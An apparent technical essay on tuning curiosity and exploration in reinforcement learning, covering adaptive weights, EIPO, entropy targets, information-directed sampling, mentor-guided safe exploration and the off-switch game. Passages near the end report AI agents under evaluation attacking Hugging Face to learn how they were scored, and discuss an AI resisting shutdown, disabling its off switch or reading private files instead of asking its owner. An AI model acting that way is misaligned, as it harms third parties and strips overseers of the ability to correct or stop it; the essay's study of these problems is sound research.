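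The method assumes that a surprise was useful if reward follows it, which can be wrong. Discounted future reward is usually highest just before the goal, whatever the agent did to get there, so the correlation tends to favour curiosity near the end of the task. In the world with the locked door, Nguyen and Nguyen instead wanted strong curiosity during the search for the key and little once the door is open.

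### When the agent is wrongly sure

Li and colleagues' scheduler lowers the weight as the agent's uncertainty falls, so it depends on that uncertainty being accurate. In the example where a wrong repair wrecks the machine, suppose the agent believes its test is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. After one reading it is 99% sure, the feedback falls to 0.08, and the agent repairs the machine. It expects to earn 0.7 per machine but loses 0.2. With the correct accuracy, the same scheduler would have run more tests and earned 0.39.

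Language models can develop this problem during training. Dai and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to its own answers. Early in ordinary training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap shrank and then vanished, which they call calibration collapse. After that, a controller that lowered curiosity whenever the model was confident would have done so whether or not the model was right. With the curiosity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. Switching curiosity off early could therefore damage the signal that a confidence-based controller relies on, though they did not test such a controller.

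Dividing by the starting uncertainty, U₀, causes a different error. The feedback is always 1 at the start, however sure the agent already is, so two agents with identical beliefs and the same choice can act differently. An agent that becomes 90% sure by testing the machine goes on to repair it. If it instead hands the job to a second agent, which starts at 90%, the second agent's weight is 8.2 and it runs another test.

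### When the world changes

A governor that has switched curiosity off needs a way to switch it on again. The scheduler can do this if the agent's model allows for change. Suppose the agent is 98.8% sure of fault A but has to wait before repairing it, and the fault has a 10% chance each day of switching to the other kind. If the model includes this chance, the agent's confidence in A falls to 89% after one day and 81% after two, and the scheduler has the agent test again. If the model treats the fault as permanent, confidence stays at 98.8% and the agent never tests again.

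A decay schedule never raises the weight again unless someone restarts it. Agent57's algorithm discards old scores and keeps trying other policies, so it can recover, but only after some games have gone badly. The correlation method can raise a weight again when rewards change. Its lower limit keeps a little curiosity in every situation, but that limit is a twentieth of the maximum and may be too low for the agent to discover the change.

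### The settings that remain

Someone still has to choose the scheduler's gain, target, quantile and two limits. For the broken machine, any gain between 0.17 and 1.8 produces the best plan. The highest value is about eleven times the lowest, a slightly narrower range than the 0.54 to 6.8 that works for a fixed weight. But the gain's range stays the same when all payoffs change scale, provided the limits don't interfere.

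The best gain depends on the number of machines. With ten machines to repair, the best plan is to test until one answer leads by two readings, which requires a gain between about 1.8 and 10. At a gain of 1, the agent tests once and averages 7.8 instead of 9.27. Nothing in the scheduler depends on how many later decisions will use the information, so the designer has to account for that number when setting the gain.

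The target can be wrong too. If fault A can come from either a worn or a loose bearing, and the test cannot distinguish them, some uncertainty will remain however often the agent tests. If the designer includes the bearing in U and leaves the target at zero, the feedback after one reading is 0.91 instead of 0.47. The weight rises to 7.5, and the agent runs the second test it should have skipped. Li and colleagues allow for a target above zero, but the designer has to know in advance how much uncertainty the available observations cannot remove.

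## Use a constraint or a ratio in place of a weight

With an adaptive controller such as Li and colleagues' feedforward-feedback scheduler, the designer still has to decide how strong curiosity should be overall. Constraints and ratio rules replace that decision. With a constraint, the designer states a result that must hold, and the algorithm adjusts the weight until it does. With a ratio rule, the agent compares regret with information directly, and the designer can work out afterwards what weight the agent's choices implied.

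### How a requirement sets the weight

Suppose the designer requires the agent to have, on average, at most 0.2 nats of uncertainty about the fault when it makes a repair. After each batch of machines, the agent corrects its weight:

β ← max(0, β + η × (average uncertainty left − 0.2))

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises when the agent leaves more uncertainty than the constraint allows and falls when it leaves less. A weight that enforces a constraint in this way is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

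If the one-step agent starts at β = 1, it tests once per machine, which leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty. The weight therefore rises until it passes 6.8, where the agent starts testing until one answer leads by two readings. That leaves 0.066 nats, so the weight falls again. It then hovers around 6.8, and the agent uses the longer procedure on about 48% of machines.

If all payoffs are ten times larger, the weight settles near 68 and the agent behaves the same way. If a full planner replaces the one-step agent, the weight settles near 0.43. The designer does not change the requirement in either case.

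The designer can still choose the wrong limit. With a limit of 0.2 nats, the one-step agent averages 0.55 per machine, less than the 0.60 it would earn by always testing once. With a looser limit of 0.4 nats, the weight falls to 0.54, the agent repairs one machine in five without testing, and its average drops to 0.48. Only a limit of 0.325 nats gives the best result, and the designer would have to solve the problem first to know that.

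### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

Another kind of requirement concerns the task reward itself. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, started from an awkward fact about curiosity bonuses: they help greatly in a few games where reward is hard to find and do harm in many where it is easy. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets the agent pursue novelty only if this costs it no task reward:

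maximise task reward + intrinsic reward

subject to: task reward = the most that any policy could earn

Unlike the policy-preserving bonuses described earlier, this constraint does not restrict the form of the bonus. But the maximum task reward that any policy could earn is unknown, so EIPO trains two policies side by side. The *task policy* learns from task reward alone, and the *mixed policy* learns from both rewards. EIPO uses the task policy's current performance in place of the maximum.

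The multiplier, α, changes what the mixed policy is paid at each step:

(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

Dividing by 1 + α shows that the weight on curiosity is 1 / (1 + α). It is 1 when α is 0, and 0.2 when α is 4. The multiplier then follows the difference between the two policies:

α ← α − η × (task reward of mixed policy − task reward of task policy)

When the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, α rises and curiosity has less influence. The reverse happens when the mixed policy earns more.

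Running both policies at once would double the data needed, so the method alternates between them. While the task policy acts, the mixed policy learns from the resulting data, and then they swap roles. A turn ends when the objective stops improving, and α changes only after a turn in which the mixed policy was learning. Learning from another policy's data is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, so the method ignores updates that would move them far apart.

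Chen and colleagues first tried this on a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus was drawn to the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, before the agent had found the reward, and rose after about a million steps, once it had.

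They then compared methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Their measure is the estimated chance that one method outscores another, where 50% means no difference:

| Comparison | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Novelty bonus at a fixed weight against no bonus | 49% |
| EIPO against no bonus | 65% |
| EIPO against a bonus that fades on a timetable | 59% |

All three rows use random network distillation (RND) as the novelty bonus, and the fixed weight is the one that worked best across the games. The uncertainty interval for the second row is 62% to 67%, so the gain is real, but the agent without a bonus still scores higher in many runs. A method that kept two policies similar without imposing a constraint did not have this advantage, which suggests that the constraint matters.

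On a few games, the researchers also tuned the fixed weight for each game, and EIPO still did better. They infer that the weight has to change during training. The weight on curiosity does not always have to fall. In *Carnival*, α dropped near the end of training, and the agent's score jumped at the same time. The lower α made the agent more curious, whereas a schedule that steadily reduced curiosity would have made it less curious.

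On the games where novelty helps most, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the best fixed-weight version's, but the difference was far smaller than the uncertainty. Its advantage on these games is that it keeps the benefit of the bonus without a search for the weight. The gains were less consistent when EIPO used a different curiosity bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting value of α and its step size may need to be adjusted to suit the bonus. If so, some tuning remains.

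The stand-in for the maximum is the weakest part of the design. If neither policy has found a reward, both earn nothing and the constraint holds. The agent can therefore use the constraint to detect when curiosity is losing reward it already knows how to earn, but not whether a better reward exists elsewhere.

Later work either changed the policy that the agent is compared against or stopped summing the rewards. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) applies the idea to any extra reward that a designer adds as a hint. It requires the agent to beat a policy trained only on those hints, instead of one trained only on the task. It also criticises EIPO's rule for taking turns as complex and for adding more settings. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026), several exploratory policies each follow an intrinsic reward,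 and a separate base policy learns from the task reward they uncover. The two rewards are never summed, so no weight between them is needed, but the designer still has to supply intrinsic rewards that produce useful exploration.

### A target for randomness

The most familiar automatic multiplier in reinforcement learning controls how randomly an agent acts. Soft actor-critic, a method often used to train robots, adds the entropy of the agent's own choice of action to its reward:

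reward + τ × H(choice of action)

The *temperature*, τ, sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay unpredictable. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe a problem with τ that β shares. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it requires a new temperature. The right temperature also changes during training, because a better policy collects larger rewards.

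Soft actor-critic can replace a fixed temperature, the weight on entropy, with a requirement that the average entropy of the agent's choices stay above a target. The temperature rises when the agent acts too predictably and falls when it acts too randomly. Because the requirement applies to the average, the agent can be decisive where one action is clearly best and random where several are about equally good. In simulated control tasks, this worked well without separate tuning for each task. A four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic learned to walk in about two hours.

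The target is usually a rule of thumb. According to *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), it is minus one nat for each dimension of the action, so a robot with eight motor commands would have a target of −8. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities. If a command ranges from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 nat is equivalent to choosing evenly within 18% of that range.)

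The target can fail when actions are separate options, such as the buttons of a game controller. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) reports that in most such environments no good policy is random enough to meet the target, so the temperature climbs until the agent acts almost at random. The paper lowers the target gradually during training, and *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses a target that falls over time. The designer then has to choose a schedule for the target instead of the weight.

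Random action is not the same as information gain. On the broken machine, the difference is complete:

| What the agent does at the 50% belief | Entropy of its choice (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always tests | 0 | 0.368 |
| Tosses a coin to pick a repair | 0.693 | 0 |

The coin toss would score higher than the test under an entropy target. Randomness helps an agent explore only indirectly, by occasionally producing an informative action. This is often good enough for a robot that can try thousands of slightly different movements. It works poorly when the useful observation requires a particular action, or a long series of them, that the agent would rarely take by chance.

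The same distinction applies to language models. During reinforcement learning, each word is an action, so a trainer can measure the entropy of the model's word choices and adjust a multiplier to keep that entropy near a target. But a model can meet the target by phrasing one solution in many ways, which does not help it find a different solution. Similarly, Dai and colleagues gave a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, but an improbable answer is not necessarily informative. A constant bonus did not raise their model's average, so holding a model's randomness at a fixed level throughout training may not be the right requirement either.

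### Regret per unit of information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, take a different route. Their rule, information-directed sampling, needs neither a weight nor a target. At each round the agent chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest *information ratio*:

Ψ = (expected regret)² / information gain about the best action

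The rule allows an action with large regret only when the action provides a lot of information. Because regret is squared, an action with half the regret needs only a quarter as much information to justify it.

The information term counts only what the agent learns about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy illustrate the reason with a shop that can display any selection of its products to a customer whose tastes it does not know. Displaying everything is always best, because the customer then picks a favourite. An agent that adds a weighted bonus for learning about the customer's tastes will remove the favourite from display to discover the second favourite, then remove that too. With 1,000 products, a weight of 0.08 is enough to make the agent start removing favourites. Information-directed sampling displays everything from the first round, since there is nothing to learn about which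 selection is best.

The ratio also leads to a guarantee. If it never exceeds Ψ, then after T rounds

expected total regret ≤ √(Ψ × H × T)

where H is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which action is best. The argument is again one of a limited budget. By the definition of the ratio, the regret in each round is at most √(Ψ × information gain), and the total information gained cannot exceed H. A sum of square roots is largest when the total is spread evenly, which gives each round H / T nats and a regret of √(Ψ × H / T). Multiplying by T gives the bound. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

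When payoffs span a range of at most 1, Ψ can always be kept to half the number of actions or less. It is smaller when one action reveals something about others. For ten actions equally likely to be best and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(5 × 2.303 × 1,000), or about 107.

Russo and Van Roy simulated this case, with each option paying 0 or 1 and its success rate drawn at random:

| Rule | Told the number of rounds | Average total regret |
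|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | No | 18.0 |
| Knowledge gradient, counting repeated measurements | Yes | 18.4 |
| Bayesian upper confidence bound | No | 22.8 |
| Thompson sampling | No | 28.1 |
| Knowledge gradient | Yes | 51.0 |
| Standard upper confidence bound (UCB1) | No | 130.7 |

Information-directed sampling did not always beat other rules. With normally distributed payoffs, an upper confidence bound had slightly lower regret than a version of information-directed sampling (53.8 against 58.4), but only after the researchers had tried many values of the bound's coefficient. With the theoretical coefficient, its regret was 157.6. Using the ratio also takes more computation. With 70 options, each decision took about 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.00003 for Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one.

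Researchers did not know whether the rule's regret grows as slowly as possible over very long runs, which led to variants such as the one in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020).

### An action that optimism never tries

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling choose only actions that might turn out to be the best, so they can miss actions that are useful only for the information they provide. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A further action gives a reward of 1 / (2θ), where θ is the number of the winning option. This reward is never more than 0.5, so the action is never the best one, but trying it once identifies the winning option.

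With 100 options, the two optimistic rules ignore this action and try the options one by one, at an average regret of 49.5. Information-directed sampling takes the revealing action once, at a regret of 0.97, and then picks the winner every time. (An agent that looked only at the next payoff would do the same here, because the revealing action pays 0.026 on average and a guess pays 0.01. The failure comes from restricting attention to possible winners.)

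The machine's test is an action of this kind. An agent that knew the fault would never run it, so Thompson sampling would always repair without testing and average 0.

### The ratio on the broken machine

As before, a test has a regret of 1.2. At the 50% belief, a repair has a regret of 1, but it yields no information by the example's convention, so its ratio is infinite. Testing has a ratio of 1.2² / 0.368 = 3.9, and mixing in some blind repairs raises it, so the agent tests.

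At the 90% belief, a repair has a regret of 0.2. If the agent tests with probability q, its ratio is

Ψ = (0.2 + q)² / (0.146 × q)

which is lowest at q = 0.2. It repairs four times out of five and tests again otherwise.

The weight behind these choices follows from a step in Russo and Van Roy's proof that the rule never needs to mix more than two actions. Any actions that the rule mixes must have the same one-step score at the weight

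implied β = expected regret / (2 × expected information gain)

At the 90% belief, the mixture has an expected regret of 0.4 and an expected gain of 0.0293 nats, so the implied weight is 0.4 / 0.0585 = 6.8. At this weight, the one-step agent is indifferent between a second test and a repair. The 0.2-nat requirement led to the same weight.

| Belief in A | Regret of a repair | Probability of testing | Implied β |
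|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 6.8 |
| 98.8% | 0.024 | 0.02 | 56 |

With the ratio rule, the agent averages 0.58 on a single machine, just below the best possible 0.60, and about 8.6 when it has ten machines to repair one after another. A fixed weight that is best for one machine averages 7.8 on ten, while one that is best for ten averages 9.27 on ten but only 0.49 on one. The ratio rule isn't the best in either case, but it does reasonably well in both without knowing how many machines there are. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies every ratio by 100, so the agent's choices stay the same.

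### Why the rule keeps testing

The second test on a single machine always loses money, so the best agent would never run it. The ratio rule can't do this, because a repair that provides no information has an infinite ratio however small its regret. The rule therefore gives some probability to an informative action until the right repair is certain.

This makes sense for the repeated decisions that Russo and Van Roy had in mind. Suppose one option is known to give a reward half the time, and another gives one either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Some agents always make the same choice at the same belief, including any agent that uses the one-step score with a fixed β. If such an agent ever picks the known option, it learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks that option forever. If it never picks the known option, it sticks with the other one even when that is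 worse. Either way, its regret can keep growing at a constant rate. Occasional random trials avoid both problems, and over many rounds they lower the average reward only slightly.

The broken-machine problem has no later rounds. A regret of 0.2 on the repair occurs once, but the rule treats it as if it would recur until the agent learned better. Removing the convention that a repair yields no information does not help. At the 50% belief, a blind repair would then have less regret than a test and yield more information (0.693 nats), so the rule would choose it. That choice would be right if the agent could repair the same machine again in the next round, but here a wrong repair is final.

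A poor test causes greater losses. When only one action is informative, the amount of information it yields cancels out of the choice of q, much as it did in the scheduler. If the test is right only 55% of the time, the rule keeps testing, with no chance of a repair, until one answer leads by five readings. This takes 23 tests on average, which reduce the reward by a total of 4.6, while the repair can add at most 1.

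Russo and Van Roy also describe a tunable version, which minimises

(expected regret)² − λ × information gain

The guarantee still holds, with λ in place of Ψ, as long as λ is at least as large as the ratio ever gets under the original rule. With λ = 2, the agent would run the 90% test once and then repair, and would reject the 55% test. But the guarantee would require a λ of about 5.5 for the 90% test, and at that value the agent sometimes tests a second time. λ is also a weight again, measured in squared payoff per nat, so it would have to grow a hundredfold if payoffs grew tenfold.

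### What the designer still has to choose

Each method replaces the price of a nat with a different decision:

| Method | What the designer chooses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Payoff given up per nat | The payoffs or the number of later decisions change |
| Limit on uncertainty | How sure to be before acting | The limit is tighter or looser than the task warrants |
| EIPO | Which policy the agent must match, and how closely | Neither policy has found the reward |
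| Soft actor-critic | How random to be on average | Randomness does not produce information |
| Information-directed sampling | What to learn, and what counts as regret | The task ends before the information can be used |

A target is the best choice when someone can justify it from outside the problem. For example, a maintenance contract might require 95% of repairs to be right, and solving for the multiplier then gives the weight that meets this target. A made-up target is no better founded than a made-up weight, although it may be easier to discuss with other people.

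EIPO's constraint has a tolerance of zero, so in principle curiosity may not lower the final task reward at all. Taken literally, this means the intrinsic reward can affect only the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. A designer who values knowledge for later tasks could allow a shortfall of, say, 5%. This directly sets how much task reward the agent may give up to learn, which is usually easier to judge than how much reward a nat of information is worth.

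Information-directed sampling needs the least input from its designer, and it suits tasks with many rounds and visible results. The designer must still specify the quantity to be learned. If the agent's model omits fault C, the ratio covers only the choice between repairs A and B, and the agent can become certain which is better even when neither would fix the problem.

The constraints in the table also apply only to averages. An agent can satisfy a limit on average regret, or match another policy's average reward, and still wreck one machine while learning about the rest.

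## Limit what the agent may do in order to learn

A well-chosen weight makes an agent gather roughly the right amount of information, but it doesn't stop the agent from causing permanent damage while gathering it. Suppose the agent with the broken machine can also stress-test it by running it at full power. The test is free and always reveals the fault, but one time in twenty it wrecks the machine for good, with a payoff of −9.

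| First action | Immediate payoff | Information gain (nats) | Score at β = 1 | Average total, including the later repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary test | −0.20 | 0.368 | 0.168 | 0.60 |
| Stress test | −0.45 | 0.693 | 0.243 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, which worked well before, the agent now runs the stress test, as it would at any weight above 0.77. It earns less on average than it would with the ordinary test, and it wrecks 5% of the machines. Two alternatives to a fixed weight would also choose the stress test. Li and colleagues' scheduler would set β between 2.1 and 3.3, and information-directed sampling would give the stress test the better ratio (3.0 against 3.9). A full planner with no information term would choose the ordinary test, but only because the payoff for a wreck is −9. At −6, it too would choose the stress test.

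In a weighted sum, an action that does an amount of harm h scores higher than doing nothing if it yields more than h / β nats. If the information term covers only the fault, the agent can gain at most 0.693 nats, so it will accept a harm of at most 0.693 × β. A broader term can justify more harm. For example, the term might also cover the condition of fourteen parts, each equally likely to be worn or sound. Cutting the machine open to inspect them always destroys it, but yields 9.7 nats and scores 0.70 at β = 1, more than either test.

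The sum also excludes any harm that the designer left out of the payoff, such as damage to other people's property. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that the agents seemed to do so mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored, according to an August investigation by the testing organisation METR.

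### An agent that has to try everything

Some theoretical agents are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this guarantee is dangerous. It requires the agent to match only the best policy available from its current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

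The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, which is called the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its destruction. An agent that loses this ability is called incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose it only by losing much of its power to act.

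Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a thousand times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 1,001st attempt brings maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every further attempt, so the agent tries everything infinitely often.

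Suppose one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. This chance approaches zero as the attempts continue, so the agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity to take that action disappears.

The result covers agents that reach the best possible value at all late times. Cohen and Hutter also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that reach it only on average over time, such as BayesExp. For the agents already known to have either guarantee, the conclusion holds even without the No Heaven assumption. AIXI lacks the guarantee because it can stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the danger. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough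 height, but he never tested it, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen, and it does not apply to a one-step agent with a fixed weight, which can stop exploring permanently. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state back to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. The practical lesson is that a designer shouldn't require the agent to eventually find the best policy whatever the world is like when that assumption is false.

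### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It either takes the action that its current beliefs rate best or hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and learns from what the mentor does. At each step it defers to the mentor with probability

p = Σ over m, k of [1 / (m² (m + 1))] × min(1, η × IG(m, k) / m)

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. IG(m, k) is the amount of information that the agent, k steps ago, expected to gain by following the mentor for m steps. This includes information about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. The coefficients add up to one, so p is an average over longer and shorter spells of mentoring. The designer still has to choose η, which plays the part of a weight. But a high η only makes the agent ask for help more often, whereas a high β makes it accept more harm.

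Mentee guarantees that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor. Again, the agent starts with a finite amount to learn, and it would gain infinite information if it kept deferring at a steady rate. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what following the mentor would earn, and it would notice if its own choices earned less. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent gives little weight to the very distant future.

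Mentee is guaranteed to explore as safely as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs and those beliefs are wrong.

They tested an approximate version in a 10 × 10 maze where entering a trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents with the stronger guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. This is a small test of the basic idea, and the mentor never entered a trap, which was the only serious mistake possible in the maze.

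*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs. It treats the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent must maximise the product of its payoffs, not their sum. A 99.9% chance of safety in each round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper shows that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often only if the mentor's behaviour comes from a set of policies simple enough to learn.

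*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also need to earn reward. It begins with an agent facing two unexplored actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. The paper assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to similar situations. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor for help.

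With this rule, both the shortfall from the mentor's reward and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so both fall towards zero per step. The proof covers worlds with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no resets. But the bound on the shortfall grows as T to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the bound per step falls by a factor of about 32 when n is 1, but by less than 2 when n is 10. The proof also assumes that the agent sees its whole situation and measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

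### Constraints, budgets and permission

Where no mentor is available, the designer can put a hard constraint outside the sum. The agent chooses the highest-scoring action, but only from those that satisfy

P(irreversible harm | action) ≤ δ

With δ at 1%, the stress test is not allowed at any weight, and at β = 1 the agent runs the ordinary test. An action gets no exception for providing more information, because the information term isn't used to decide which actions are allowed.

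The constraint depends on the agent's estimate of the risk. If the agent believes that stress tests wreck one machine in 200 when they actually wreck one in 20, it may wrongly conclude that the tests meet the constraint. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier work that allows for catastrophe mostly assumes either that the agent knows in advance exactly which actions cause it, or that the agent knows a completely safe policy and gets periodic resets. Neither assumption holds for an agent exploring an unfamiliar world. Risk also accumulates when the limit applies to each action separately. A hundred independent actions with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

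An exploration budget limits the total risk an agent may take in order to learn. If the designer allows a total risk of 1% for a whole job, the agent can take at most ten steps with a risk of 0.1% each. A budget can also limit time, money or wear. If the agent in the warehouse may lose at most 1 on each machine before repairing it, it has to stop reading serial numbers after five. The designer has to decide whether the budget counts average or worst-case losses. The stress test's average loss of 0.45 fits into a budget of 1, but its worst-case loss of 9 does not. Average losses are a reasonable measure when later gains can make up for them, but for permanent damage, the worst case or the total probability of damage is a better measure.

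The designer can also require a person's permission for any step that the agent couldn't reverse. Cohen and colleagues list earlier methods that apply a similar test automatically, such as taking only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state. Asking permission lets a person judge whether a particular permanent change matters, since some, such as drilling a hole in a casing, may be harmless. But answering requests takes attention, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to apply limited oversight as a problem in its own right. If an agent asks about everything, the person may start approving requests without reading them.

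These limits work best together. A budget can limit ordinary testing, a constraint can rule out known disasters, and a permission requirement can cover irreversible steps whose risk the agent can't estimate. All three depend on the agent, or a separate check, recognising a dangerous step before the agent takes it.

### Asking because the answer is useful

An outside rule can force an agent to ask, but an agent that is unsure what people want can also have its own reason to ask. In an *assistance game*, an agent tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing exactly what that payoff is, and treats what the person does as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

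Suppose the repair will erase the machine's stored settings. The agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the owner doesn't need them, which would make the repair worth +1, and a 5% chance that they are irreplaceable, which would make it worth −9. If the agent goes ahead, its expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. If it asks first and the owner answers correctly, it repairs the machine only if the settings aren't needed, and its expected payoff is 0.95. Asking is therefore worth 0.45. This is the value of information described earlier, except that the information comes from a person, and it can be calculated without β.

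Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always decides correctly, letting the person decide is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that its plan could turn out either way. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer, and so does its tolerance for human error:

| Chance that erasing is harmful | Payoff from going ahead | Value of a correct answer | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
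|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column assumes that the owner is equally likely to err in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

An agent that is certain of a person's wishes will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. People sometimes want an agent that won't defer to a fallible person. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the problem as one in which the person signals their preferences. It concludes that when the person has limited rationality, the agent will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what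 the person wants.

Uncertainty is not always enough, because the agent may know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely:

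| Installed version | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user should approve only on the new version, which gives an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the user benefits from being bypassed, despite being perfectly rational. If the user knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user somewhat more information, or the assistant somewhat less, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

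These results come from simple models in which the agent and the person have the same payoff and asking doesn't reduce it. If asking reduced the payoff by 0.1 in the repair example, the agent would stop asking once the chance of harm fell to 0.5%. There is some evidence that larger assistance games can be solved. *The Oversight Game* cites AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft when there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that an agent can infer a goal and help with it, but it isn't evidence that a powerful agent would accept shutdown.

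### When the agent expects to learn nothing more

An agent that defers only to get information has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that is trying to learn what people want. The AI considers only three possibilities, that people want the world filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and all three are badly wrong.

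The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its horrified programmers reach for the off switch. Their reaction rules out blue, leaving two theories. By its own standard, the AI does best if it prevents the shutdown, finds out which theory is right, and then acts on it. The argument for deference left out this option and compared only guessing with allowing the shutdown. If the AI guesses, it expects to be right half the time, so allowing the shutdown looks better if people pursuing their own goals would satisfy the AI's goal more than half as well as the AI could if it knew the truth.

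If an agent can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act without people, it has a reason to stay switched on until then, even before it has finished learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that *The Off-Switch Game* allows for something like this, since an agent with another source of the information people provide may prefer to disable its switch, learn, and only then decide. In the repair example, an agent that could read the owner's private files to find out whether the settings matter might not ask the owner at all.

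Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and helped develop assistance games, replies that the example starts with an AI that is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. An AI with broad initial beliefs would stay unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. Even continuing to observe might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, so the AI should let people judge that too. If the designers excluded the exact truth but included something 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted.

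Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops asking when it expects no further evidence worth having, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but not one that lets people correct it.

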